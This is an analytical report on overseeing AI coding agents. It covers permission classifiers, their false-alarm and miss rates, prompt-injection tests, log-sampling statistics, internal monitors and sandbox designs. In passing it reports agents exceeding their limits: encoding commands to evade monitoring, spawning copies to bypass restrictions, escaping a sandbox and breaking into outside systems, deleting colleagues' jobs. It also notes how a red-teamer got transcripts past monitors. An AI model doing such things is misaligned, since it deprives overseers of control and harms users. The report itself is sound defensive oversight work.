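The reasoning stage misses about ten additional harmful actions but avoids about 81,000 false alarms. At the illustrative costs used earlier, $50 per harm and five cents per false alarm, it adds about $520 in harm and saves about $4,050 in false alarms.

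Even with both stages, 98% of flags are wrong. Reading all 4,083 flags at half a minute each would take a person about 34 hours. That person would also be looking for correct flags that are nearly as rare as the targets in Wolfe's harder condition, where people missed 30% of targets.

Auto mode can work with so many false alarms because the agent handles them instead of the user. After a false alarm, the agent has to try again, and Anthropic says it usually finds another way to do the task. If each false alarm ended the session, a rate of 0.4% would give a session with 500 checked actions an 87% chance of ending early, assuming the false alarms were independent. At that rate, false alarms alone would take about 5,000 checked actions on average to reach the limit of 20 denials.

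When a person reads every flag, the designer has to be stricter. OpenAI accepted a somewhat lower catch rate for its automated code reviewer so that developers would trust what it reported. It judges a reported problem by this formula:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

When 2% of flags are correct and each correct one saves $50, a flag is worth $1 on average. An engineer paid $60 an hour who spends half a minute reviewing it costs 50 cents. That leaves 50 cents per flag to cover the disruption from false alarms, so the flag is barely worth sending to a person.

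Retries add risk because each one gives the classifier another chance to miss. If an agent keeps trying versions of the same harmful action and the classifier has an independent 17% chance of missing each one, there is a 43% chance that one gets through before the third denial. The real figure is probably lower, since a classifier that blocks one version will tend to block similar ones. It could be higher in unattended sessions, where the third denial doesn't stop the agent.

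A large number of denials doesn't show that a classifier is useful. At the software company Gusto, roughly 10% of sessions included a denial, which Vorwerck considers evidence that the classifier is useful. But with a 0.4% false-alarm rate, a session with about 26 checked actions has a 10% chance of a false alarm. Gusto would have to examine the denials to know how many prevented harm.

### Why consent is the hard part

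In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier misjudged what the user had agreed to, as in the "clean up the PR" case. In another type of miss, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session, and the classifier treated that approval as covering the next action too.

Recognising danger is often easier than judging what the user wanted, because the danger is visible in the command itself. A command that overwrites history on a server looks dangerous whoever runs it. But the user may never have thought about whether they wanted its effects. Someone who asks for old branches to be cleaned up, for example, may have no view on the shared copies until one disappears. Anthropic tried to fix these errors by rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

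Under the current rules, users must be specific when they approve an action, and each approval normally covers only one action. According to Anthropic, telling the agent "you can force-push" does not clear the block on overwriting a branch's history, because the user hasn't named the branch. For a few categories, chiefly sending data outside the organisation, the classifier blocks the action even if the user asks for it. This prevents misses caused by misjudging consent, but a user who wants to send the data has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

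A user's prohibitions can also get lost. If someone says "don't push", the classifier looks for that message in the conversation each time it checks an action. But in a long session the program shortens the conversation to save space, and the message may disappear. Anthropic tells users who need a guarantee to write a fixed rule that blocks the command, which is a form of hardening.

### An independent test

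*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous instructions. The researchers wrote 128 prompts that asked an agent to delete branches or stored files, cancel jobs, or restart services. The prompts varied in how clearly they named the target, how many targets they covered and how much was at stake. For each prompt, the researchers decided in advance which items the agent was allowed to act on, based on the user's name, the ticket number and whether the item belonged to testing or production.

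The agent took 253 actions that changed something, of which 142 were harmful under these rules. Auto mode blocked 27 of the harmful actions and allowed 115, a miss rate of 81% (95% interval: 74% to 87%). The same agent safely completed 29.7% of tasks with no checks and 32.8% with auto mode, a difference of about four tasks.

Part of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% comes from actions that the classifier didn't check. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files in the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it often edited the list directly, and auto mode doesn't check such edits. The agent made 93 of these edits, 51 of them harmful. Of the 160 actions the classifier did check, it missed 70% of the harmful ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

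The rest of the gap probably comes from how the two groups found their harmful actions. Anthropic's 52 came from real sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample excludes harm that nobody noticed. Ji and colleagues applied a fixed rule to every action and placed forbidden items next to permitted ones, so their sample includes plenty of harm that looks routine. They describe their results as a stress test and say the two miss rates aren't directly comparable.

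There are other reasons not to apply the 81% to ordinary use. The environment was artificial, the researchers ran each prompt only once, and one type of task, deleting stored files, produced 78 of the 115 misses. Without those tasks, the miss rate would still be 64%. A model labelled each action as harmful or not, but a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Changing the other six would barely change the result.

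The classifier was more likely to notice a command that deleted many things at once than one that deleted a single wrong thing, which matters particularly for small harms. For instance, it rarely flagged a command to delete one branch belonging to a colleague. Its miss rate was 94% for the narrowest requests and 78% for the broadest. The difference comes partly from the mix of tasks, but it makes sense because a mass deletion looks more dangerous than a precise mistake, which can pass for ordinary work.

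In the earlier worked example, the check saves more than it costs only if it catches more than 44% of the harm. A classifier that performed as it did in Anthropic's test would easily exceed that threshold, but one that performed as it did here would cost more than it saved. Teams can expect results nearer Anthropic's if they give agents precise instructions, and more misses if they write vague ones such as "tidy up the old jobs".

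The study describes auto mode as it was in April 2026. Anthropic has since changed the classifier's model and given it more information, but most edits in the project folder still skip the check. A team that keeps live operational files there could move them elsewhere, since auto mode checks edits outside the folder.

### Tests with deliberate attacks

Testers measure deliberate attacks separately from ordinary mistakes. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks and gave Anthropic a set of the successful ones. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. It also improved on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but let through about 2% of those the old one had caught.

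In a second evaluation, the testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models it tested with auto mode on. The success rate was 5.83% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex Auto-review.

These figures are limited evidence about the classifiers because the underlying models differed so much in how well they resisted attacks. Without such checks, attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against the latest Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing to catch, while auto-review stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also released a new version by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

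Anthropic ran or commissioned all the tests that favour auto mode, including the experiment with 1,053 testers. The results could still be right, and Anthropic did publish the unflattering 17%, but it chose the comparisons and has a product to sell. The programmer Simon Willison, who had predicted a serious security disaster involving coding agents in 2026, responded to the prompt-injection results by asking for more independent confirmation and said he would love to be proved wrong (Willison, 2026).

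### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex lets its agent work freely inside a sandbox and requires approval only for actions that cross the boundary, such as reaching the network or editing files outside it. With Auto-review on, a separate agent approves or denies these requests in place of the user.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times, over 200 times as often as auto-review did.

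| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip the check | Reads, most project edits, actions that the user's rules allow | Anything the sandbox allows |
| What the checker reads | User's messages and agent's commands | These, plus tool output and the agent's visible messages |
| False alarms | 0.4% of real actions | About 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
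| Misses on overeager actions | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of artificial cases |
| Hands back control after | 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session | 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

Auto-review's lower miss rate doesn't show that it is the better checker, because OpenAI tested it on artificial cases and Anthropic used real ones. The choice of cases can change the miss rate considerably. Auto-review denied 99.3% of artificial prompt-injection cases in three categories of attack, but 90.2% when OpenAI included every category. OpenAI says most of the additional misses weren't serious, and its researchers often agreed with the decision to allow them.

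The false-alarm rates were also measured differently. OpenAI counted how often Auto-review refused an action that a user had approved. Users approve nearly everything, so some of those refusals may have been right.

The two companies disagree about what the checker should read. Auto-review receives tool output and can look things up, though according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* it rarely does. It could therefore check who owns a job before letting the agent cancel it. But it also reads text that an attacker may have written, and messages in which the agent may argue for its own request. The results of Anthropic's test favoured leaving out both kinds of text, but the test used one classifier and 52 overeager actions, so another model might handle the extra material better.

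The sandbox also changes the base rate of harmful actions among those reviewed. The reviewer checks only about 7% of actions, and those are presumably riskier than the rest, so a larger share of its flags should be correct. But it doesn't check actions inside the sandbox, so an agent can ruin the user's uncommitted work there without review. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that Auto-review isn't a defence against a model that hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look innocent. OpenAI advises users who get too many reviews to adjust the sandbox's boundary, for instance by adding a scratch folder the agent can write to, rather than teach the reviewer to approve more.

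### Which decisions to leave to people

Users of auto mode still keep some decisions for themselves. Vorwerck reports that an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out, and that a manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails and chat messages. These actions are too infrequent to overwhelm the user with prompts, and a sent message is hard to take back.

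Claude Code lets users require an approval prompt before particular commands run, such as those that push code to a server. The rule matches the text of the command, and Anthropic cautions that the same push written differently won't trigger it. A team that needs every push approved would do better to enforce that on the server.

Showing people fewer prompts probably isn't enough to make them reliable, since testers rejected only 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. People may do better at reviewing plans. Users reject plans far more often than commands, perhaps because a plan describes what will happen in ordinary language, but Anthropic hasn't reported how many harmful steps users catch that way.

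A company can measure this for its own reviewers by copying the experiment. It could occasionally replace the text of a prompt or one step of a plan with a dangerous action that can't run, and count how often reviewers object. Telling them the result each time might also help them notice the next dangerous action, as feedback did in Wolfe's experiments, though they would probably reject more harmless actions too.

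## Reviewing logs afterwards: samples and full coverage

Someone reviewing logs can often see the result of an action, such as a complaint from the colleague whose job the agent cancelled. A live check happens before the result is known. Log review also doesn't slow the agent down, and the overseer can choose how much of the log to cover. But the action has already run by the time it is reviewed, and some of the damage may be permanent.

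How much of the log an overseer needs to review depends on their goal. To catch every harmful action, for example to restore each deleted branch, they need to review nearly everything. If they review a share s of all actions and catch a fraction d of the harmful ones they review, they find s × d of all harmful actions. With a 1% sample and an 80% catch rate, they find only 0.8%.

Discovering a new kind of harm takes far less reviewing, because one clear example can be enough. In October 2026, Anthropic reported unintended actions by Claude, including cases where it used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Few people would have thought to search for that in advance, but after seeing one case, an overseer can search every log for the addresses of shortening services with almost no effort.

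To estimate a harm's rate to within 20% of its true value with 95% confidence, an overseer has to find about 100 cases, because the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases found.

### How many reviews it takes

Suppose the overseer reviews n actions chosen at random. Each review finds a harm with probability b × d, the base rate times the catch rate. The chance that all n reviews find nothing is (1 − b × d)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one harmful action is

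1 − (1 − b × d)ⁿ

The table applies this to a month with 10 million actions, 100 of them harmful, and a catch rate of 80%.

| Actions reviewed | Harmful actions found, on average | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 375,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 8 | over 99.9% |
| 10,000,000 | 80 | nearly 100% |

A 1% sample therefore has only a slightly better than even chance of including at least one harmful action, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 375,000 reviews. That number depends on how rare the harm is and hardly at all on the size of the log, so 375,000 reviews would also be enough for a billion actions with the same base rate.

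But they would not give a good estimate. After finding three cases, the overseer could conclude only that the month probably contained between about 20 and 290 harmful actions. Even reviewing all 10 million actions would find only about 80 cases, so estimating the agent's underlying rate to within 20% would take more than a month of logs.

A review that finds nothing still gives an upper bound on the base rate. Setting the chance of a clean result to 5% gives (1 − b × d)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the upper bound on b is roughly 3/(n × d). With a perfect reviewer (d = 1), this becomes the 3/n given earlier, which statisticians call the rule of three.

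In the example, 100,000 reviews find nothing 45% of the time. When that happens, the ceiling is a rate of 3/80,000, or 375 harmful actions in the month, nearly four times the real number. An overseer could truthfully report "we checked 100,000 actions and found no problems", but that result would rule out very little.

### Measuring the reviewer

These formulas need a catch rate, which the overseer can measure by planting known harmful cases in the log and counting how many the reviewer finds. This is more practical than rereading the actions that the reviewer passed, because the 20 harmful actions that a full review misses in the example are mixed in with nearly 10 million harmless ones.

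Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes a small test of this kind. Staff planted five transcripts (each the record of one agent's run) from an internal exercise in a day's traffic, and the second stage of the company's log monitor surfaced four of them. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. At 28%, a clean sample of 100,000 would still be consistent with more than 1,000 harmful actions in the example.

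The number of flags can't replace a count of confirmed harms. If a reviewer flags 0.4% of harmless actions, it will flag 0.4000% of a log with no harm in it and 0.4008% of the log in the example, a difference too small to notice in practice. Changing the reviewer can also affect the number of flags much more than a change in the agents' behaviour would. After Anthropic let one of its monitors reason before answering, it flagged 1% of internal traffic, up from 0.3%. The traffic may have changed too, but the increase doesn't show that the agents had become three times worse.

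Planted cases also show whether the reviewer is running at all. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes an eleven-month gap in checks for biological misuse. For about 133 million exchanges with outside contractors, a setting switched off both the blocking classifiers and the record of what they flagged. The missing flags would have looked like an absence of misuse to anyone reading that record. Because Anthropic had kept transcripts, it could review them later, and it found no evidence of concerning misuse. A planted test case each week would probably have exposed the gap much sooner.

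### Sampling risky actions more heavily

An overseer can find more harm with the same number of reviews by concentrating on the riskiest actions. Suppose again that 5% of actions, such as deletions and outgoing messages, account for 90% of the harm, and that the overseer uses 90,000 of 100,000 reviews on this group.

| | Risky types | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 500,000 | 9,500,000 |
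| Harmful actions | 90 | 10 |
| Reviews | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Share reviewed | 18% | about 0.1% |
| Harmful actions found, on average | 13 | 0.01 |
| Harmful actions each find represents | about 7 | about 1,190 |

The same budget now finds about 13 harmful actions, where a uniform sample finds 0.8 on average, and it almost never finds none.

The raw result overstates how common the harm is because the overseer focused on actions that were more likely to be harmful. Thirteen finds in 100,000 reviews implies one harmful action in 7,700, but the true rate is one in 100,000. To correct this, the overseer divides each find by the chance that the review would have included and caught it. Each find among the risky types counts as 1/(0.18 × 0.8), or about 7 harmful actions, so 13 finds give an estimate of about 90, which matches the true number.

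The correction works badly for the rest of the log. The 10,000 reviews of that group usually find nothing, which gives an estimate of zero, but occasionally they find one case and the estimate jumps by nearly 1,200. The zero is misleading because, by the rule of three, there could still be as many as about 3,560 harmful actions among the supposedly safe types when the reviews find nothing. The overseer therefore knows almost nothing about 95% of actions, despite knowing a good deal about the risky group.

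Splitting the budget evenly would be better here. The overseer would still find about seven cases among the risky types, which is plenty to show what is going wrong, and the ceiling for everything else would fall from about 3,560 to 710. Risk-weighted sampling depends on someone's opinion of what is risky, so a reasonable number of reviews should test that opinion.

### OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents

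In March 2026 OpenAI said it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic with GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model. The monitor reads the whole conversation, including the agent's tool calls and written reasoning, and people review the more serious cases within 30 minutes.

By then the monitor had run for five months and covered tens of millions of transcripts, according to the trade publication IT Brief UK. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because OpenAI staff were testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for signs such as coherent scheming, where a model follows its own hidden plan.

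A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, few enough for people to read carefully. The count isn't a usable base rate because so many alerts came from tests. Many small harms would also presumably rank below moderate severity.

The absence of top-level alerts is more informative. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one in 6.7 million on the rate of such cases, provided the monitor detects them all. If it detects only half, the bound doubles. If a scheming model could hide from the monitor completely, the absence of alerts would provide no evidence about scheming.

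OpenAI also compared the monitor with reports from employees. The monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported independently, as well as others they might have missed. This is encouraging, but employees report what they notice, so the comparison mostly covers conspicuous cases. The number of reports also matters. If employees had reported 20 cases and the monitor had flagged them all, its miss rate on similar cases could still be as high as 14%.

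The monitor has clearly worked as a way of discovering kinds of harm. It found agents encoding commands in ways that got around monitoring, calling other copies of themselves to bypass restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI attributes this behaviour mainly to the agents being overeager to finish the user's task.

The remaining 0.1% comes mostly from custom and local setups. Out of tens of millions of transcripts, that would be tens of thousands, and they aren't a random sample. An engineer who builds a custom setup may well be doing something the standard tools don't allow.

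Thirty minutes is fast for a log review, and fast enough to prevent some harms. Someone can revoke an exposed access token or take down a public file before anyone uses it. Reviewing sooner doesn't help once an email has been sent or a file permanently deleted, because neither can be undone.

### Anthropic's routine coverage

Anthropic reviews some of its internal traffic in full and samples the rest. In February 2026, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), a Claude model monitored at least 10% of code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees. Some of the remaining employees had opted out, for instance because they handled user data that needed privacy protections the monitor couldn't yet provide. The monitor produced about 10,000 flags a week. Another model removed common kinds of false alarm, and a researcher read summaries of the remaining flags, along with about 20 full transcripts.

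By April the company had two monitors. One reads only what the agent writes, including its reasoning, and the other also reads the instructions and earlier messages the agent received. Anthropic gave these rates for most internal users.

| Traffic | What the monitor reads | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with extended reasoning, from the most common agent programs | Agent's output | All |
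| Other responses with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Agent's output | 5% |
| Tool calls that take actions, from the most common agent programs | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Prompt and output | An additional 0.02% |

The second monitor also reads everything the first one flags. Further filters then reduce the flags to about 50 transcripts a week for researchers to read, close to the number of alerts OpenAI reported.

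Reviewing 25% of tool calls covers more than 25% of them, because the monitor also sees what the agent did earlier in the same run. A harmful call followed by ten more has a 96% chance of appearing in at least one review, while a harmful call at the very end has only a 25% chance. At the 0.2% rate, a harmful call followed by ten more has only about a 2% chance.

However, the monitor becomes less accurate when it reads more of the transcript. On one set of hard test cases, it caught 87% of harmful transcripts. It caught 63% when Anthropic added 200,000 tokens (word fragments) of harmless material before each case, and 32% when Anthropic added the same amount after each case as well. Anthropic considers the 32% figure less realistic because in practice the monitor runs many times on a long transcript.

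Later filters can also screen out small harms. In two incidents, Claude Mythos Preview, an early Mythos-class model, accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The monitor's first stage flagged both incidents, but no researcher saw them through the monitor. Anthropic thinks the second stage probably dropped them because it concentrates on catastrophic risks. The company says it would like the system to surface such cases.

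That is a sensible priority for a company worried about sabotage, but a monitor with a high measured catch rate may therefore be poor at finding small harms. Most of Anthropic's tests used deliberate attacks. The test closest to ordinary overeagerness used seven real transcripts that staff had selected for reckless behaviour or security risk, and the current monitor caught five. An overseer who cares about deleted branches should plant examples of them in the log and count how many reach a person.

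Some agents were not logged at all. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive cluster. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks off, and one of these deleted many jobs. Anthropic learned of the agents from the missing jobs. It believes the agent that deleted them meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to confirm this.

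The people affected are often the best at detecting this sort of harm, because they notice when their work disappears. They should have an easy way to report lost files. The overseer also needs a log to find out why the files were lost, since the people affected can't explain it.

### Doubts about Anthropic's monitoring

METR, an independent research group that evaluates AI models, has examined Anthropic's monitoring twice. In early 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks trying to get harmful transcripts past the monitors. Most attack strategies largely failed against the current version of the monitors, but it caught almost none of the transcripts that used the best strategy. The exercise exposed several new weaknesses. Anthropic has fixed some of them and says none was as serious as those it already knew about.

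The second examination was a review of Anthropic's August claim that misalignment (models acting against their developers' or users' intentions) posed a low risk of catastrophe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but more because the models had limited capabilities than because of the safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version.

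Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but asked for no redactions. The review concerns catastrophes, so it doesn't directly measure how well Anthropic finds small harms. But weak monitoring is a problem for small harms too, because all the sampling formulas depend on the catch rate.

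Anthropic's case for log review also has a weak step. Anthropic argues that a model that attempted sabotage once would probably do so several times, giving the monitor several chances to catch it. Suppose a model attacks independently at each of n opportunities with probability p, and chooses p to maximise its chance of attacking exactly once. For large n, that chance is only about 37%, so about 63% of the time the model attacks either never or at least twice.

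But the 63% includes the cases in which the model never attacks. When it does attack, it attacks more than once only about 42% of the time. Anthropic adds that a real model would be unlikely to choose p so well, but this helps the argument only if the model errs towards attacking more often. The argument is much stronger for small harms caused by overeagerness, because an agent that misreads "clean up" has no reason to stop after one mistake.

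### Searching old transcripts

After learning of an unfamiliar kind of incident, the overseer may need to review past logs that the routine monitor covered poorly or not at all. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company did this in July 2026 after OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from a sealed sandbox during an evaluation. Anthropic's monitoring work had not covered evaluations, and the company generally reviewed only a sample of their transcripts afterwards.

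The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have had internet access. It found three incidents in which models had broken into outside systems during security tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. Anthropic had used an AI agent for the search to save time, and the agent missed another set of transcripts in which the model also had access. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

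A larger sample of the 141,000 transcripts would not have found that incident, because it wasn't among them. The sampling formula gives the chance of finding a harm if it is in the log the overseer searches, but doesn't include the chance that it is in another log.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million of them, about 2%, with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity.

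The first pass made the search affordable. At the illustrative price of $0.002 a review, 481 million reviews would cost $962,000 and 9.2 million would cost $18,400. Transcripts are much longer than single actions, so both costs would be higher in practice, but the ratio would be similar. However, the filter would miss an agent that deleted a colleague's files on an internal cluster without leaving a web address in the transcript.

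Finding the four known incidents again is a useful but small test of the search. A search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The test is weaker still if the designers had those incidents in mind when they built the filter.

Later detection tools have gaps as well: when Anthropic tested new offline monitors on the incidents, they missed the worst one.

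The fourth incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Nobody could have found it in these transcripts if Anthropic had deleted them after 30 days. Keeping logs for longer takes more storage and exposes private data, so an overseer might keep full records of risky actions for a year and only a sample of the rest. The overseer could still use the sample to estimate how often a newly discovered harm had occurred.

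### What to do with a finding

When reviewers find a harmful action in the logs, they can correct that one case, such as by restoring a deleted branch, or make a repair that stops that whole class of harm. Anthropic says it expects to do both after an incident. Staff would reverse the consequences of the action, look for similar actions and reverse those, then change security settings or monitors to prevent a repeat. In the longer term, they might also change the model's training.

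For small harms, most of the value of reviewing logs comes from fixing the cause. Suppose one misunderstanding leads to 20 harmful actions a month, costing $50 each, in the system that takes 10 million actions. Removing the cause saves $1,000 a month, while restoring one branch saves at most $50.

A 95% chance of finding at least one of these cases takes about 1.9 million reviews, which cost about $3,750 at $0.002 each. If the reviewer flags 0.4% of harmless actions, an engineer would also have to read 7,500 false alarms. At half a minute each and $60 an hour, that adds about another $3,750. The total of $7,500 pays for itself in under eight months, not counting the cost of the repair. Correcting the same cases one by one would require a full review every month. Each full review would cost $20,000, not counting the time spent reading flags, and would recover at most $800.

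By the same calculation, if a misunderstanding causes one $50 harm a month, finding it with the same confidence takes more than 37 million reviews. Fixing it saves only $600 a year, so the overseer is better off waiting for someone to complain. Random sampling tends to find the most common harms first, and when harms are similar in size, those are also the ones most worth fixing.

Anthropic says its staff are less likely to investigate failures that are rare and have no clear path to a major incident. That is reasonable for one deleted branch, but the person reviewing it may not know whether it is the only one or one of fifty. They could find out with a quick search of the whole log for the same pattern before anyone decides whether to investigate.

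Reviewers can also dismiss correct findings. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to the environments it uses to train its models, flagged more than 10% of them for defects, and reinstated those only after staff had fixed them. It also rebuilt the review process to require that each repaired environment be certified again. Even so, Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes approved flawed environments because they treated correct flags as false alarms. Reviewers can easily fall into this habit when most flags are wrong.

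The overseer should also check that a repair worked. Suppose a harm used to occur 20 times in 10 million actions. To show with a random sample that it has become rarer, the overseer would have to review about 1.9 million actions without finding it again, which is as much reviewing as it took to find the problem. But the overseer now knows what to look for and can search the entire log for that one pattern.

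## Permissions, sandboxes and reversible actions

When a log review shows that agents keep deleting the wrong records, the system's owner can often solve the problem by changing what the agents can do or by making deletions easy to reverse. Making deletions reversible also helps with mistakes that nobody thought to forbid.

### One mistaken deletion

Suppose someone at an online shop asks an agent to "remove the old test customers", meaning the ones in the test copy of the database. While looking for the connection settings, the agent finds a file with the production password. It connects to the live database and, in less than a second, deletes the records of 4,000 customers who haven't ordered in a year, most of them real people. Staff notice a week later, when a customer can't log in, and the shop's only backup is three months old.

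Any one of six measures would have changed the outcome.

| Measure | What happens to the deletion | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| File isolation: the agent can open only its project folder | The agent never finds the password | Someone saves a password in the project folder |
| Network isolation: outbound traffic is blocked by default | The agent can't connect to the live database | The agent does harm at an address on the allowed list |
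| Narrow credential: the agent's account can only read live data | The database rejects the command | Some agents need to delete things to do their job |
| Fixed refusal: no command may delete more than 100 customers | The database rejects the command | The agent deletes 100 at a time |
| Staged execution: the database hides deleted records and erases them 30 days later | Staff unhide the records | Nobody notices for 30 days |
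| Hourly snapshots, kept for a month | Staff copy the customers back | Changes made since the last snapshot are lost |

Version control protects code much as snapshots protect data. One command undoes a bad edit, but version control can't restore work that nobody saved to it.

The first four measures stop the deletion even if everyone involved, including the agent, believes it is correct. The narrow credential is probably the most dependable, because the database enforces it wherever the agent runs. It is also the one people are most tempted to weaken, because when the user does want to delete live records, someone has to grant access, and the easiest way is to grant it permanently. A grant that expires after an hour avoids this.

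The last two measures work only if the agent can't undo them. If its account can also delete snapshots, a broad enough clean-up will delete the customer records along with their snapshots.

Measures can also back each other up. If the network block is open 1% of the time, the credential is too broad 5% of the time, and the two failures are unrelated, both fail together only 0.05% of the time. But if one engineer sets up both in a hurry, they may well fail at the same time.

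### What a sandbox saves and costs

Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code in 2025 that combines file and network isolation. In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the company explained that the sandbox needs both, because an agent with an open network could send out any private file it can read, and an agent with free access to files could change the settings that confine it. Anthropic reported that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use.

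That figure measures interruptions, not harm. A user who used to see 100 prompts a day would see 16, and the other 84 actions would run inside the sandbox without a prompt. Testers in Anthropic's later experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so removing those 84 prompts loses little protection. But Anthropic didn't publish how many harmful actions the sandbox had contained. That number would be hard to get, because an action that fails inside a sandbox often leaves nothing to report.

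The same post describes a narrow credential for the version of Claude Code that runs in a browser. A separate program outside the sandbox holds the real password for the code server. The agent sends each request to this program, which adds the password only if the request is for the one branch the agent is working on. An agent that misreads "clean up old branches" can therefore damage its own branch but not a colleague's.

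Hardening a whole company takes far more work than sandboxing one agent. In April 2026, Anthropic began a security effort that moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. Most teams had met their goals by early summer. If those engineers spent an average of two months on it, that is 25 years of engineering time. They set the company's computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and cut the number of accounts with permanent access to customer data or the models. Anthropic was mainly worried about theft and attacks, so not all of that time should be counted as work to prevent agent mistakes such as deleted branches, but the same changes also limit what an agent can reach when it makes a mistake.

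### Separating instructions from data

Prompt injection is harder to contain with ordinary permissions, because the agent may need all of its access for the user's real task. If that task involves reading email and sending files, the assistant needs permission to do both, and an instruction planted in one email could make it send a file to a stranger.

CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, deals with this by dividing the work between two models:

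1. The first model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that carries it out. It never reads the emails, so nothing in them can add a step to the program.
2. The second model reads the emails and extracts what the program needs, such as an address. It has no tools, so a planted instruction can't make it do anything except return the wrong text.
3. The software that runs the program keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before each use of a tool, it applies fixed rules to that record. A rule might say, for example, that a file can go only to people who already have access to it.

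The third step is necessary because an attacker could still redirect the file by supplying a false address, without changing the program.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks such as handling email and bank payments, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with a guarantee against this kind of attack. The same agent without the defence completed 84%. An earlier version of the paper reported 67% for CaMeL, so the researchers recovered much of the loss within months. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent on a typical task.

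Whether CaMeL is worth the seven-point drop in completed tasks depends on how often attacks would succeed without it. If a failed task costs $2 of someone's time, CaMeL costs 14 cents per task in lost work. It would pay for itself if it prevented at least one $1,000 attack in about every 7,000 tasks. Successful attacks might be that frequent for an agent that reads mail from strangers, but almost certainly not for one that reads only its own company's files.

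CaMeL does little about overeagerness. If the first model takes "remove the old test customers" to mean customers in the live database, it will write a program that deletes them. Every step will trace back to a trusted user, so only a rule about the live database would stop the deletion.

Later in 2025, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues described several arrangements in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that follow one principle: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with serious consequences. In one pattern, the agent commits to its list of steps before it reads anything. In another, it can choose only from a list of approved actions. These patterns are easier to build than CaMeL, but they limit the agent to tasks that someone can plan in advance.

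### How long an undo has to last

An undo is useful only if someone notices the mistake while it still works. Suppose people take ten days on average to notice a wrong deletion, with the same chance of noticing each day. If the system keeps deleted records for W days, the share they can still recover is

1 − e^(−W/10)

Keeping records for a week would save about half of them, and keeping them for 30 days would save 95%. Storing them for the extra three weeks is usually cheap compared with recreating them, though privacy law may require a company to erase some data sooner.

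Reversibility also gives an overseer more time to review logs. If every deletion can be undone for a month, a review that takes two days is fast enough.

A delay can do the same for actions that can't be undone. Nobody can recall an email once it has left the company's server, but the server can hold it for half an hour before sending it. OpenAI has people review its monitor's more serious alerts within 30 minutes, so a hold of that length would let them cancel a harmful email before it goes out. Every harmless email would also arrive half an hour late, which may not matter for a newsletter but would be frustrating in a conversation.

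Patil and colleagues argued in *GoEX* (2024) that people find it much easier to judge an action after seeing its result than to approve it in advance. Their system therefore runs the action, shows the user the result and offers an undo. When an action can't be undone, the system tries to limit the possible damage beforehand by restricting what the agent can reach.

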